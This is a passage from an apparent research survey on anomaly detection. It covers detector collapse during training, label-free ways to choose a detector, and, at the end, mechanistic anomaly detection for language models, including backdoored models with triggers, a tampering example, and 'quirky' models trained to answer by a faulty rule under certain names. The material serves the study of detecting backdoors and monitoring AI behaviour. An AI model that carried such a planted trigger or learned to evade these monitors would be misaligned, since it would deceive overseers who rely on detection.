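| 0.5 | 0.0425 | 0.21 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.0401 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.0400 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |

The ranking flips when *b* reaches about 0.93. Between the last two rows, the loss falls by less than 0.0001 while AUROC falls from 1 to 0. Held-out ordinary cases at the same four points would have the same loss, so a developer using validation loss would choose the last row. The ordinary cases barely vary in the second coordinate, so errors there add little to the loss, but the anomaly stands out only in that coordinate. An anomaly at (3, 0) would score 0.6 in every row and would always be detected.

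The result depends on one multiplier being fixed at 0.8. If training could adjust both multipliers, gradient descent would learn the first about 100 times as fast, because ordinary cases have 100 times the variance in that coordinate. As both scores shrank, the anomaly's would settle at about 30 times the ordinary score, and AUROC would stay at 1 until the loss was exactly zero. With the multiplier fixed, detection fails early only because some error on ordinary cases persists. Real networks usually have such an error too, because of a narrow middle layer or noise in the data.

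### How much detection falls in experiments

De Melo Costa and colleagues tested for the collapse on ADBench, a collection of 47 tabular datasets from health care, finance and other fields. They trained three kinds of detector for 3,000 epochs on a cardiotocography dataset, which contains recordings of fetal heart rate. Each detector's AUROC peaked early and then declined, although the training loss kept falling. The drop from peak to final AUROC was 0.128 for the autoencoder, 0.051 for contraction matching and 0.017 for rectified flow. The best epoch varied by more than a factor of 100.

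They also trained six detectors for 100 epochs on each of six datasets. The table gives the drop from the peak to the last epoch, averaged over three random seeds. Two of the detectors are autoencoder variants. Another, random-distance prediction, trains a network to predict distances between randomly transformed cases.

| Detector | Vertebral | Annthyroid | Pima | Ionosphere | WDBC | Cardio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
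| Denoising autoencoder | 0.022 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Targeted-collapse autoencoder | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.065 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.019 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| Random-distance prediction | 0.106 | 0.030 | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Rectified flow | 0.018 | 0.110 | 0.091 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| Contraction matching | 0.218 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.072 | 0.002 | 0.015 |

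Twenty of the 36 drops are below 0.02, and eight are above 0.05. The measure somewhat overstates the problem, because a drop from the peak can never be negative, so random fluctuations in AUROC would produce positive numbers even if training did no lasting harm. The largest drop is on the vertebral data, where the detector that De Melo Costa and colleagues recommend has an AUROC of only 0.550. When they later ran a nearly unconstrained network on all 47 datasets, the drop exceeded 0.02 on 14 of them. Collapse is therefore a risk with these detectors, but 100 epochs of training did little damage on most datasets.

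With contraction matching, validation loss gave no warning of the collapse because the network had learned to hit its target on new ordinary cases. The error on held-out ordinary cases stayed close to the training error throughout, with a median difference of 0.01, far smaller than the gap between ordinary and anomalous scores. An overfitted network does well on its training cases but badly on new ordinary cases, so validation loss rises and the developer knows to stop. De Melo Costa and colleagues report this comparison only for contraction matching, and an autoencoder with little training data could also overfit.

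### Tying the score to nearby training cases

De Melo Costa and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of locality. A detector has locality if the score at each point depends mostly on the training cases near it. Nearest-neighbour distance has this property by design, since a case far from every training case always gets a high score. A neural network trained on a fixed target doesn't have it, because the loss doesn't constrain the network's output far from the training data.

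Their own detector, kernel contraction matching, involves no neural network. It rebuilds each case as a weighted average of the training cases, with weights that shrink with distance:

weight of a training case ∝ exp(−distance² ÷ 2*h*²)

The bandwidth *h* sets how quickly a training case's influence fades with distance, and a case's score is its distance from its rebuilt version. The rebuilt version is an average of training cases, so it always lies within the region they enclose, and the score is at least the distance to that region. In the worked example, the region is a thin rectangle that extends only to 0.1 in the second coordinate, so the anomaly at (0, 3) scores at least 2.9 at any bandwidth.

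This detector had a mean AUROC of 0.871 over the 47 datasets, compared with about 0.83 for an autoencoder. Two other detectors scored 0.865 and 0.860, too close to distinguish from it. Contraction matching with a neural network scored 0.843 when De Melo Costa and colleagues ran it without tuning the number of epochs. Its developers had reported 0.867 on the same datasets, so choosing when to stop training may account for much of its published performance.

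The method chooses the kernel detector's bandwidth using only ordinary data. It rebuilds each training case from the others and picks the bandwidth with the lowest average error, leaving out the 10% of cases with the highest error because some may be undetected anomalies. This is a form of validation loss, and it seems to work well here. A lower error on ordinary cases is less risky when the detector cannot copy distant anomalies.

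For developers who need a trainable network, De Melo Costa and colleagues propose limiting how far its output can move from the kernel average, so that its score always stays within a set radius of the kernel detector's. With a radius of 0.5 (in units of standardised data), AUROC fell by less than 0.02 from its peak to the end of training on 42 of the 47 datasets. In runs of 500 epochs on four datasets, the drop was at most 0.002, compared with 0.018 to 0.069 for the nearly unconstrained network. The constraint prevented the damage from training, but the final AUROC was on average no better than the kernel detector's.

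The guarantee covers only anomalies outside the region that the training cases enclose. In the worked example, a case at (0, 0) is equally far from all four ordinary points, so their weighted average is (0, 0) and the score is 0. The kernel detector would rate this case as more normal than any ordinary one, although its nearest ordinary neighbour is one unit away. Nearest-neighbour distance would catch it. De Melo Costa and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test anomalies of this kind separately. For an AI agent, such an anomaly might be a session that combines steps from two ordinary kinds of task in a harmful way. Locality also requires a sensible measure of distance, which depends on how the developer scales each feature.

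### Stopping early without labelled anomalies

Many developers stop training early. For very wide networks, De Melo Costa and colleagues show mathematically that training time controls how closely the network can fit its targets. Without labelled anomalies, though, a developer needs another way to choose when to stop.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *EntropyStop*, propose a stopping rule for training data that already contains some unlabelled anomalies. Ordinary cases are more numerous and resemble one another, so the network usually fits them first and the anomalies later. In between, a few anomalies account for most of the total loss. The method looks for this stage by computing each case's share *u* of the total loss over a fixed sample, and then the entropy of those shares:

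loss entropy = −(sum of *u* × log *u*)

Entropy is high when the loss is spread evenly across cases, and it falls as a few cases come to account for most of the loss. Training stops once entropy has gone a set number of steps without falling reasonably smoothly to a new low, and the developer keeps the checkpoint with the lowest entropy.

Suppose the sample contains all five cases from the worked example, including the anomaly. At *b* = 0, the anomaly accounts for 98% of the total squared error, and the entropy is 0.13. At *b* = 0.95, the entropy is 1.59, close to its maximum of log 5 (1.61). The rule would correctly prefer the earlier checkpoint. But if the sample contains only the four ordinary cases, their losses are always equal, and the entropy stays at log 4 regardless of the anomaly's loss.

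On the 47 ADBench datasets, early stopping raised an autoencoder's mean AUROC from 0.741 to 0.768 and took, on average, less than 8% of the usual training time. It raised Deep SVDD's mean from 0.637 to 0.679, but choosing the best checkpoint for each dataset, which requires labels, would have raised it to 0.747. Entropy closely tracked AUROC on only a little more than half of the datasets. Huang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to datasets whose labels cover only one type of anomaly, so that cases labelled ordinary have some of the highest losses. The same problem will often arise with a monitor built to detect one target deviation.

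EntropyStop addresses contamination, which is a different problem from convergence collapse. In the clean-data runs that Huang and colleagues show, the autoencoder's AUROC rose steadily until training converged. The drops that De Melo Costa and colleagues found came after training on ordinary data alone. Huang and colleagues did not test their rule in that situation, and the worked example suggests that it could fail there. (Choosing among different detectors without labels raises further problems.)

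### Detectors that keep training during use

Some developers keep updating a detector after deployment, a practice called test-time adaptation, so that it keeps up with changes in ordinary behaviour. One danger is that the detector will train on the anomalies it should catch. In *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether updates would reliably help if that danger were removed.

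The experiments used autoencoders that monitor time series, such as readings from servers, spacecraft and water-treatment plants. They covered 180 settings, combining nine groups of datasets, four optimiser configurations and five random seeds. Each experiment compared a frozen detector with one that kept training, but only on new points that the benchmark labels as normal. No real developer would have those labels. The updating detector scored each stretch of data before training on it, so an update could affect only later scores.

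The updates lowered the reconstruction loss on the ordinary points in all 180 settings, but detection got worse in 75 of them. Mao and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across true-positive rates. The area increased by more than half a percentage point in 90 settings. The changes ranged from a drop of 21.7 points to a gain of 58.4.

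Most of the 75 declines were small. Four datasets accounted for 55 of them, none larger than 2.3 points. The other 20 came from Daphnet, a dataset of movement recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, where detection got worse in every setting, by an average of 8.75 points. On four other datasets, every setting improved. Updating on ordinary data was therefore often worthwhile, but a developer could not tell from the fall in loss alone whether it had helped.

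The size of the fall in loss was somewhat more informative. Larger falls tended to go with larger improvements in detection, with a rank correlation of 0.605, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agreed exactly. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.020 to 0.811, so the data is compatible with a strong relationship or with none. The interval is wide because settings that share a dataset tend to give similar results, so the 180 settings provide much less evidence than 180 independent experiments would.

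Mao and colleagues also tried a rule that a developer could use in practice, which updates only on points whose scores fall below a fixed threshold. It clearly helped in just 27 settings. Using the true labels instead helped in another 63, so keeping anomalies out of the updates does matter. In the remaining 90 settings, neither method clearly helped. These experiments involve changing data and continual updates, so they don't directly test convergence collapse, but they show that lower loss can fail to improve detection even when every training point is ordinary.

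### A detector that did not decline

Longer training doesn't harm every detector that uses squared error. *Flow Mismatching* (Chen, Moradi et al., 2026) trained a network on images of undamaged products and materials and used it to find defects. Across checkpoints from epoch 100 to epoch 2,000, detection improved quickly at first and then levelled off, with no sustained decline. The final model had an AUROC of 0.987 on MVTec-AD, a benchmark with 15 categories of objects and textures.

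The network learns flow matching, a way of turning random noise into realistic images. Each training step mixes a noise image *x*₀ and an ordinary image *x*₁ in proportions 1 − *t* and *t*, and the network learns to predict the difference *x*₁ − *x*₀ from the mixture. To score a test image, the detector mixes it with noise in the same way and compares the network's prediction with the actual difference. If the image has a defect, the prediction points towards an undamaged product, so it doesn't match the actual difference.

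Many pairs of noise and image produce the same mixture, so the network's input doesn't determine its target. The loss therefore can't reach zero, and the best possible prediction is an average over all those pairs. That average depends on what ordinary images look like, so even a perfectly trained network retains information about where the ordinary data lies.

Chen and colleagues prove that the average score of a perfect network has two parts. The first is the uncertainty that remains about the image given the mixture. The second is zero for ordinary images and grows as the distribution of test images departs from the ordinary one. In their example, ordinary values come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and anomalies from one with mean 1.5, both with standard deviation 0.5. At *t* = 0.6, the average score is 0.36 for ordinary values and 2.43 for anomalies. A perfectly trained contraction-matching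 detector would give both groups a score of 0.

Chen and colleagues also ran contraction matching on the same images. They limited training to 50 epochs because they expected the network to learn to negate any input, including defective ones. The detector's AUROC was 0.639. They do not report results for longer training, so this is weaker evidence of collapse than the ADBench runs.

Real flow-matching networks also make errors away from the ordinary data, and these errors can cancel part of the signal. In one artificial example, they reduced the score of an extreme anomaly by 85%, although the anomaly groups still ranked almost as well as with a perfect network. Performance stayed level over 2,000 epochs on one benchmark, but the proof doesn't guarantee this for other data.

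Before training, a developer can check for the risk of convergence collapse by asking whether some simple rule would achieve zero loss without any knowledge of the ordinary data. An autoencoder has such a rule, which is to copy the input. Flow matching and density models such as Glow do not. Passing this check rules out only one kind of failure, though, because those density models still scored images of house numbers as more normal than the photographs they were trained on.

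## Picking one detector from many without labelled anomalies

A developer who has ruled out detectors prone to collapse may still have dozens of candidates that differ in algorithm, settings or training time. Without labelled deviations, the developer can't choose by measuring how well each candidate detects real ones. Researchers have tried several substitutes, including agreement among the candidates, the spread of scores on ordinary data, artificial deviations, and unlabelled data that probably contains a few real deviations. Some of these work much better than validation loss, but all depend on assumptions about the deviations.

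### The lowest validation loss

The usual rule is to keep the candidate with the lowest validation loss. Kunte and colleagues tested this rule on 28 autoencoders for detecting faulty car sounds. The networks had one to seven compression blocks, with 4 to 32 filters in each.

The network with the lowest validation error had only one block, so it compressed the recordings least and could probably copy faults almost as well as healthy sounds. Its AUROC across five kinds of fault was 0.53, barely above chance. The 28 networks averaged 0.74, so choosing one at random would have been much better on average. The best network had six blocks and an AUROC of 0.88.

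### Agreement among candidates

The first large comparison of other label-free rules had discouraging results. Ma, Zhao and colleagues tested seven of them on 39 detection tasks in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (2021). On each task, each rule was used to choose from 297 candidate detectors, made by running eight non-neural algorithms with many different settings.

Three of the rules judged each candidate on its own. One divides the cases into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, then prefers candidates whose scores vary little within each group but differ greatly between them. Ma and colleagues point out that this rule would rate a detector as excellent if it gave every case a 0 or a 1 at random. Another rule, which took more than 16 days to run on the largest dataset, checks whether the cases with high scores are also easy to separate from the rest of the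 data. None of the three did significantly better than choosing a candidate at random.

The other four rules were based on agreement among the candidates. In the simplest, every candidate scores every case, and the developer measures how similarly each pair ranks the cases, then picks the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others. The idea is that good detectors should find roughly the same anomalies, while bad ones go wrong in different ways. These rules did beat random choice, with a mean area under the precision–recall curve of about 0.37 to 0.40, depending on the rule, compared with 0.34 for a random candidate.

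However, an isolation forest with randomly chosen settings also averaged 0.40. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high scores to cases that it isolates in few splits. It takes little time to train, so there was no reason to train 297 candidates and choose among them. Ma and colleagues concluded that none of the seven rules would be useful in practice. There was plenty of room for a better rule, because the isolation forest was only about as good as the 84th best candidate on each task, and other algorithms beat it on 28 of the 39 tasks.

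Choosing the detector that agrees most with the others also fails when most candidates share a flaw. The density models that scored images of house numbers as more normal than photographs agreed with one another, so this rule would have chosen one of them.

### The spread of ordinary scores

A detector separates two groups well if the gap between their average scores is large compared with the spread within each group. Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, use a standard inequality to turn this into a guarantee. If deviations score higher than ordinary cases on average, then

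AUROC ≥ gap² ÷ (gap² + variance of ordinary scores + variance of deviation scores)

With a gap of 2 and both variances equal to 1, AUROC must be at least 0.67. If the scores are Gaussian, it is 0.92, so the guarantee can be loose. Reducing the variance of the ordinary scores to 0.25 raises the minimum to 0.76. A developer can measure only that variance, of the three quantities, from ordinary data, which suggests choosing the candidate whose ordinary scores vary least.

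Wilkinghoff and Tan tested the rule on 174 selection tasks, using detectors that find machine faults from sound. A pretrained audio network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the anomaly score is the logarithm of the distance to the nearest ordinary recording. Four audio networks, each with 52 ways of combining successive moments of a recording, gave 208 candidates. On average, a randomly chosen candidate had an AUROC 7.93 percentage points below that of the best candidate for the task, while the candidate with the lowest variance was 5.53 points below. The improvement of 2.40 points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.73 to 3.07, so scores on ordinary recordings contain some information about detection performance.

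The rule works poorly across different audio networks because variance depends on scale. Halving all of a candidate's scores cuts their variance to a quarter without changing its AUROC. The inequality doesn't have this problem, because halving the scores also cuts the squared gap to a quarter. A developer who knew the gap could therefore compare candidates fairly, but the gap depends on the deviations.

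The researchers also tested whether low variance could help choose between two ways of scoring the same candidate, one of which adjusts the distance for how densely the ordinary recordings are packed nearby. The adjusted scores had lower variance in every case, so the rule always selected them. They were usually the better choice, but always adjusting would have given the same results without comparing variances.

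### Adding pseudo-anomalies

A pseudo-anomaly is an artificial deviation that stands in for a real one and lets the developer estimate the missing gap. The developer makes pseudo-anomalies, scores them and held-out ordinary cases with each candidate detector, and chooses the detector that separates the two groups best. The developer can measure separation by the AUROC on these two groups, or by the minimum AUROC from the inequality above, computed with the pseudo-anomalies' scores in place of the real deviations' scores.

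Wilkinghoff and Tan compared nine kinds of pseudo-anomaly, and the table shows seven of them. The numbers are percentage points of AUROC lost relative to the best candidate, averaged over all tasks and both scoring methods. Choosing at random loses 7.93 points, and choosing by lowest variance loses 5.53.

| Pseudo-anomalies | Loss when choosing by minimum AUROC | Loss when choosing by AUROC on pseudo-anomalies |
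|---|---|---|
| Pieces of different ordinary recordings joined together | 8.62 | 8.47 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.36 | 7.89 |
| Samples from a Gaussian fitted to ordinary data | 5.67 | 6.29 |
| Each feature copied from a randomly chosen ordinary recording | 4.97 | 5.54 |
| Recordings of other types of machine | 4.98 | 5.31 |
| Recordings made under other operating conditions | 4.41 | 4.80 |
| A mixture of four kinds | 4.33 | 4.28 |

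The best pseudo-anomalies recovered nearly half of the performance lost by choosing at random, but the worst gave slightly worse results than random choice. Joined recordings probably fail because the detector summarises the whole recording, and a summary of several ordinary recordings still looks ordinary. Gaussian noise is so easy to detect that many candidates score a perfect AUROC on it, so AUROC can't rank them. The minimum AUROC still differs among those candidates, which may be why selecting by it gave much better results with noise.

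Real recordings from other machines or operating conditions were among the best substitutes for labelled anomalies. They sound like machines, and they differ from the ordinary recordings in ways that real machines can differ. But using them requires labels for the machine type and operating condition, which a developer may not have. A developer without those labels can make substitutes by copying each feature from a different ordinary recording, which usually produces an unusual combination of ordinary values.

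This last method compared well with selection by real anomalies. Wilkinghoff and Tan chose the candidate that best detected real anomalies on one set of tasks and applied it to a separate set. With adjusted scores, this choice lost 4.76 points on the separate set, compared with 3.67 for selection with copied features. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.05 to 2.09 points, so the advantage could be negligible. We also know which pseudo-anomalies worked best only because the benchmark has labels. Without labels, a developer could have picked joined recordings, which were useless, and had no way to find out.

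### Pseudo-anomalies for particular faults

Domain knowledge can help a developer guess what deviations will look like. Kunte and colleagues represent each car recording as a spectrogram, an image that shows how loud each frequency is at each motor speed. Many mechanical faults add a tone whose frequency rises in proportion to motor speed, which appears as a sloping line. A knock at one speed appears as a line parallel to the frequency axis, and a constant hum as a line parallel to the speed axis. The researchers therefore drew all three kinds of line on healthy spectrograms by making the sound there 12 to 30 decibels louder.

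With 100 healthy recordings and 100 of these pseudo-anomalies, they chose the same network they would have chosen with real labels, which had six blocks and an AUROC of 0.88. It detected wind noise and electrical interference from the inverter almost perfectly, and its AUROC was 0.97 on whining and 0.89 on rotational imbalance.

Modulation, a throbbing sound that occurs when two tones have nearly the same frequency, was the exception. The network's AUROC on it was only 0.60. The correlation between candidates' performance on the pseudo-anomalies and their performance on the fault was 0.57 for modulation, compared with 0.90 to 0.99 for the other four faults. The modulation fault adds two faint tones very close to a loud one that healthy cars also produce. The pseudo-anomalies were much louder, and few were as close to an existing tone, so a candidate could detect them without being able to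 detect modulation. The size of the affected area doesn't explain the difference, since whining changes even less of the spectrogram.

Better pseudo-anomalies might not have helped much here, because all 28 networks had difficulty with modulation. A selection rule can only find a good detector if the candidates include one.

The results on the other faults may also somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers synthesised the faults themselves, and three of the five consist of added tones, much like one kind of pseudo-anomaly, whereas faults in real cars could resemble the pseudo-anomalies less closely. The equivalent for an AI monitor would be to choose a detector using artificial attacks and then test it on attacks from the same generator.

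The best network also depends on which fault matters most. When Kunte and colleagues chose a network using real modulation faults, they got a smaller one with an AUROC of 0.97 on imbalance, compared with 0.89 for the network that did best across all five faults. An owner who cares mainly about imbalance should therefore not choose by average performance on a broad mixture of pseudo-anomalies.

### Unlabelled data that contains some deviations

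Developers often have two sets of data, one that is almost certainly ordinary and one that may contain deviations, such as last month's traffic. If the ordinary cases in both sets come from the same distribution, any difference between the sets is due to deviations. A good detector should then flag more cases in the second set than in the first, and a developer can count the flags in each set without knowing which are correct.

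Physicists use this idea to look for new particles. A new particle would produce extra collisions within a certain range of energies, so they compare the collisions in that range with a background sample that should contain only known physics. In one approach, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its output as an anomaly score. In *How to pick the best anomaly detector?*, Hein, Kasieczka and colleagues (2025) tested how to choose among such classifiers, using simulated collisions to which they added a known number of signal events.

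The usual choice is the classifier with the lowest validation loss. Unlike a one-class detector's loss, this loss depends on the deviations, but it averages over all events, nearly all of which are ordinary. In one run with 400 signal events, the classifier began to detect the signal only after about 30 epochs. By then it was already overfitting to chance differences between ordinary events and its validation loss was rising, so stopping at the lowest loss would have missed every useful checkpoint.

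Hein and colleagues propose a measure called ARGOS instead. If the detector flags a share *s* of the unlabelled set and a share *b* of the background sample, then

ARGOS = *s* ÷ √*b* − √*b*

This compares the number of extra alarms with the random variation expected in the number of false alarms. Suppose 1% of the unlabelled set are deviations, and the detector flags half of them and 1% of ordinary cases. Then *s* is 0.0149, *b* is 0.01, and ARGOS is 0.049. A detector that flagged none of the deviations at the same false-positive rate would score slightly below zero. When the background sample is accurate, ARGOS rises with the true-positive rate at any fixed false-positive rate. In practice, the researchers use its highest value over all thresholds, so they choose a threshold as well as a detector.

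They judged the results by the true-positive rate divided by the square root of the false-positive rate, which measures how much a detector strengthens the evidence for a signal. With the least accurate of three background samples, as the number of signal events decreased, this figure fell below 10 at 900 events when they chose epochs by loss, but not until about 600 when they chose by ARGOS. ARGOS also worked better than loss for choosing settings and types of classifier, though not quite as well as true labels.

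Siddiquee, Rafsani and colleagues (2026), in *AUCp*, developed a similar rule for medical images. They treat every unlabelled image as abnormal, even though many are healthy, and compute the AUROC against known healthy images. If ρ is the share of the unlabelled images that are healthy, and healthy images in both sets come from the same distribution, then

AUCp = (1 − ρ) × AUROC + ρ × 0.5

A detector can't distinguish the healthy images in the unlabelled set from other healthy images, so they contribute an AUROC of 0.5 to AUCp. This makes AUCp closer to 0.5 than the true AUROC, but it ranks detectors in the same order, apart from sampling error.

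In the experiments on Alzheimer's disease, AUCp correlated strongly with the true AUROC across checkpoints (0.96 and 0.97 on two groups of scans). The previous selection rule, which measured how realistic the model's generated images were, had correlations of 0.57 and 0.48. Siddiquee and colleagues also compared AUCp with reconstruction loss for choosing checkpoints of six kinds of autoencoder on seven datasets. AUCp chose a better checkpoint in 31 of the 42 comparisons and a worse one in seven, but the average gain in AUROC was only about 0.01. AUCp can't help much when a detector's checkpoints are all about equally good.

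Between 40% and 70% of the unlabelled images in those seven datasets were abnormal. The rule becomes unreliable when deviations are rare. If one case in a thousand is a deviation, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 has an expected AUCp of 0.5004, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.6 has 0.5001. Even with 100,000 cases in each set, the standard error of each value is about 0.0013, much larger than the difference between them. ARGOS can do better with rare deviations because it uses only the highest-scoring cases, but it still needs enough real deviations to produce a visible excess of alarms.

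Both rules also assume that ordinary behaviour is the same in the two sets. If last month's traffic includes many new but legitimate users, a detector that flags new users will have a high AUCp. The physicists have the same problem when their background samples are inaccurate. Hein and colleagues warn that using ARGOS to choose features would favour those for which the background sample is least accurate.

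### A few real labels

Even a few real deviations make most of these assumptions unnecessary, but performance measured on so few examples is unreliable. To study this, *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) compares 14 detectors on artificial data in which faulty products surround healthy ones in a roughly spherical shell. The training sets have 1,000 to 10,000 examples, with fault rates from 0.05% to 20%. At the lowest rate, even the largest training set has only five faulty examples.

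Wheat and colleagues found that the number of faulty examples mattered much more than the number of healthy ones. With fewer than 20 faulty examples, detectors that ignore the labels and measure distance or local density did best. With around 30 to 50, methods that train on the labels improved greatly. Detectors trained on smaller datasets performed worse in testing than in validation, which makes it risky to choose the detector with the best validation AUROC.

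Some of this drop is expected even if nothing is wrong with the detectors. Suppose 14 detectors all have a true AUROC of 0.85, and the validation set has 20 faulty examples and many healthy ones. Each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05, so the highest could easily be above 0.9. On new data, the detector with that score will have an AUROC of about 0.85. The developer loses nothing by choosing it, since the others are no better, but will expect too much of it. If the detectors' true AUROCs differ, errors of this size can also lead the developer to choose a worse one.

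### Test labels in graph benchmarks

Published comparisons can have the same problem, because researchers sometimes use the test labels to choose which version of a detector to report. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (Lu and Yan, 2026) examined this in graph-level anomaly detection, where each case is a whole network, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. The detectors train only on normal graphs, but the code of UB-GOLD, a standard benchmark, keeps the checkpoint with the highest AUROC on the labelled test set. UB-GOLD's paper disclosed that its settings came from test results but did not mention the checkpoint rule. Eight of 14 other released codebases also used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings.

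Lu and Yan retrained the benchmark's 12 detectors on nine datasets and compared ways of choosing a checkpoint from the same training run. Choosing by test labels gave an average AUROC 5.12 points higher than keeping the last checkpoint, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.97 to 6.24. They then chose checkpoints on half of the test graphs and measured AUROC on the other half. About half of the gain disappeared, so that half had come from choosing and reporting on the same labels. The rest was a real benefit, but a developer needs labelled anomalies to get it.

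The same two detectors ranked highest under every rule for choosing checkpoints, but the order of the others changed. The leaked labels therefore affected the scores and the choice among middling detectors more than the choice of the best detector.

A high AUROC on these benchmarks may also reflect simple differences between the two groups, such as graph size. Lu and Yan made new anomalies by altering normal molecules without changing the number of atoms or bonds, for instance by replacing a six-sided ring with a smaller ring and a short chain. Most of the 12 detectors missed many of these changes, although simply counting small substructures was enough to detect them. Lu and Yan had chosen the checkpoints with the lowest average score on held-out normal graphs, but a poor choice of checkpoint probably explains only a few of the misses. On the nine ordinary datasets, choosing with labels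 gained only about 2.5 points over the last checkpoint, measured on graphs not used for the choice. Most of these detectors seem not to have learned the relevant structure at any point in training.

### Scores that point the wrong way

Detectors other than the image density models can have an AUROC well below 0.5, sometimes because of a fault in the benchmark. In two of UB-GOLD's toxicity datasets, Lu and Yan found that the code trained detectors on active molecules as the normal class, then counted active molecules as anomalies in testing. Detectors that learned the training data better would tend to have lower AUROCs. Lu and Yan excluded both datasets. They also had to reverse the output of one detector because it gave each graph's probability of being normal instead of an anomaly score.

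In other cases, the labels are right but the detector tends to score anomalies as more normal than normal data. The direction of a detector's score can change between domains and even during a single training run. In medical experiments by Siddiquee and colleagues, a plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.83 on retinal photographs but 0.37 on lymph-node tissue, after training on healthy images of each kind. Choosing its checkpoint by reconstruction loss gave almost the same result on the tissue. A different method, trained to recognise patches pasted into healthy images, had an AUROC of 0.22 on brain tumours at the end of training, but 0.83 at the checkpoint chosen by AUCp.

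As with the image density models, reversing the autoencoder's score would help on one dataset and hurt on the other, so the developer needs evidence from the domain where the detector will run. AUCp can provide it when deviations are common. If half of the unlabelled tissue images are abnormal, an AUROC of 0.37 gives an AUCp of about 0.43, which in a large sample is a clear warning that the detector is inverted. When deviations are rare, AUCp no longer gives this warning, but a few labelled examples can. With 20 real deviations and many ordinary cases, an AUROC of 0.37 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the developer would usually notice the inversion. That sample is too small to choose between detectors with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.88.

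## Detecting when a language model answers for unusual reasons

A language model can give an ordinary answer for an unusual reason. For example, it may behave well only because it has not yet received the phrase that an attacker trained it to react to. Mechanistic anomaly detection compares how a model produces an output with how it produces outputs in trusted cases, and flags the output if the two differ. Its users usually have no labelled examples of anomalies, so they also struggle to choose among detectors.

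### The diamond and the cameras

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's essay *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Suppose several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay there, but the model predicts only images. A robber could tamper with the cameras or leave a fake diamond, and the images would look the same as if nobody had touched the real one.

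The proposed solution starts with cases in which nobody tampered with anything, so the diamond appeared on camera because it was there. Researchers would look for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model predicts images of a diamond in these cases. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one moment to the next. A detector would then check whether the explanation still applies in each new case. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the explanation fails even though the image doesn't change, because the image now stays the same due to the robber copying the diamond's appearance.

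Let *f*(*x*) measure some property of the model's output on input *x*, such as how strongly the model predicts a visible diamond. This number varies among the trusted cases for certain reasons. Given a new input *x*\*, the detector has to estimate how much of the difference between *f*(*x*\*) and the trusted average comes from those same reasons. This differs from detecting unusual inputs, because a model may process a strange input normally or an innocuous one abnormally.

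When the Alignment Research Center published the essay, it was still trying to develop an adequate definition of "explanation". In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik acknowledges that there is also no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. He suggests working on benchmarks where most people would agree about which cases are anomalous. In each benchmark, the detector gets a model and a set of trusted inputs, and must sort other inputs into normal and anomalous.

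Many of these benchmarks use planted behaviour, also called a backdoor. Researchers train a model to behave normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular tag. Because they know which inputs activate the planted behaviour, they can measure how well a detector finds those inputs.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

In December 2023, the research group EleutherAI published experiments on "quirky" language models. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 12 sets of questions about subjects such as arithmetic and the populations of cities. The models learned to answer as accurately as they could when the prompt named Alice and to use a faulty rule when it named Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so an anomaly detector has to flag any use of the rule, even when the answer is correct.

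The researchers trained the detectors only on easy questions with Alice's name, then tested them on hard questions with either name. This made the task more realistic, because ordinary cases also change after deployment. A good detector should ignore the change in difficulty and flag only the questions with Bob's name.

In early results, the average AUROC was 0.95, and it was close to 0.99 on datasets where the model had learned Bob's behaviour well. However, a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising the names, so EleutherAI made a harder version with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted questions use four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions use 12 other names of each kind. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports results for this version on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

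The researchers decided when to stop training the quirky language model by its validation loss, which measured how well it gave both characters' answers to held-out questions. Because this was not a detector's loss, the experiments can't show whether a detector with a lower validation loss detects better. The stopping rule still affected the results, because a detector can't find a faulty rule that the model doesn't use, and on some datasets the loss began to rise before the model had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently.

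### How the detectors score an answer

Most of the detectors read the model's activations at one or more layers. The simplest score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average trusted case while allowing for how the activations normally vary together:

distance of *x* = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

Here *x* is the list of activations for the new case, *μ* is the average list for trusted cases, and Σ is their covariance matrix. For example, suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9, because the two activations normally rise and fall together. Another score, the local outlier factor, compares how densely trusted cases surround the new case with how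 densely they surround its neighbours.

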